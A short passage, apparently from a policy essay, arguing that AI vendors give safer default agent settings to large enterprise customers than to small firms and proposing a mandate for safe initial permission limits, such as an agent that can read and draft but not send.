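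Vendors tend to give the most protection to the customers who need it least. Anthropic made auto mode the default for Team plans with a week's notice, but kept it opt-in for Enterprise customers at first to give their administrators time to review it. A mandate could reverse this by requiring safe initial limits for firms that have never changed a setting, while letting large firms choose their own. The accountancy firm would then start with an agent that can read and draft but not send, even if nobody there had seen the notice.
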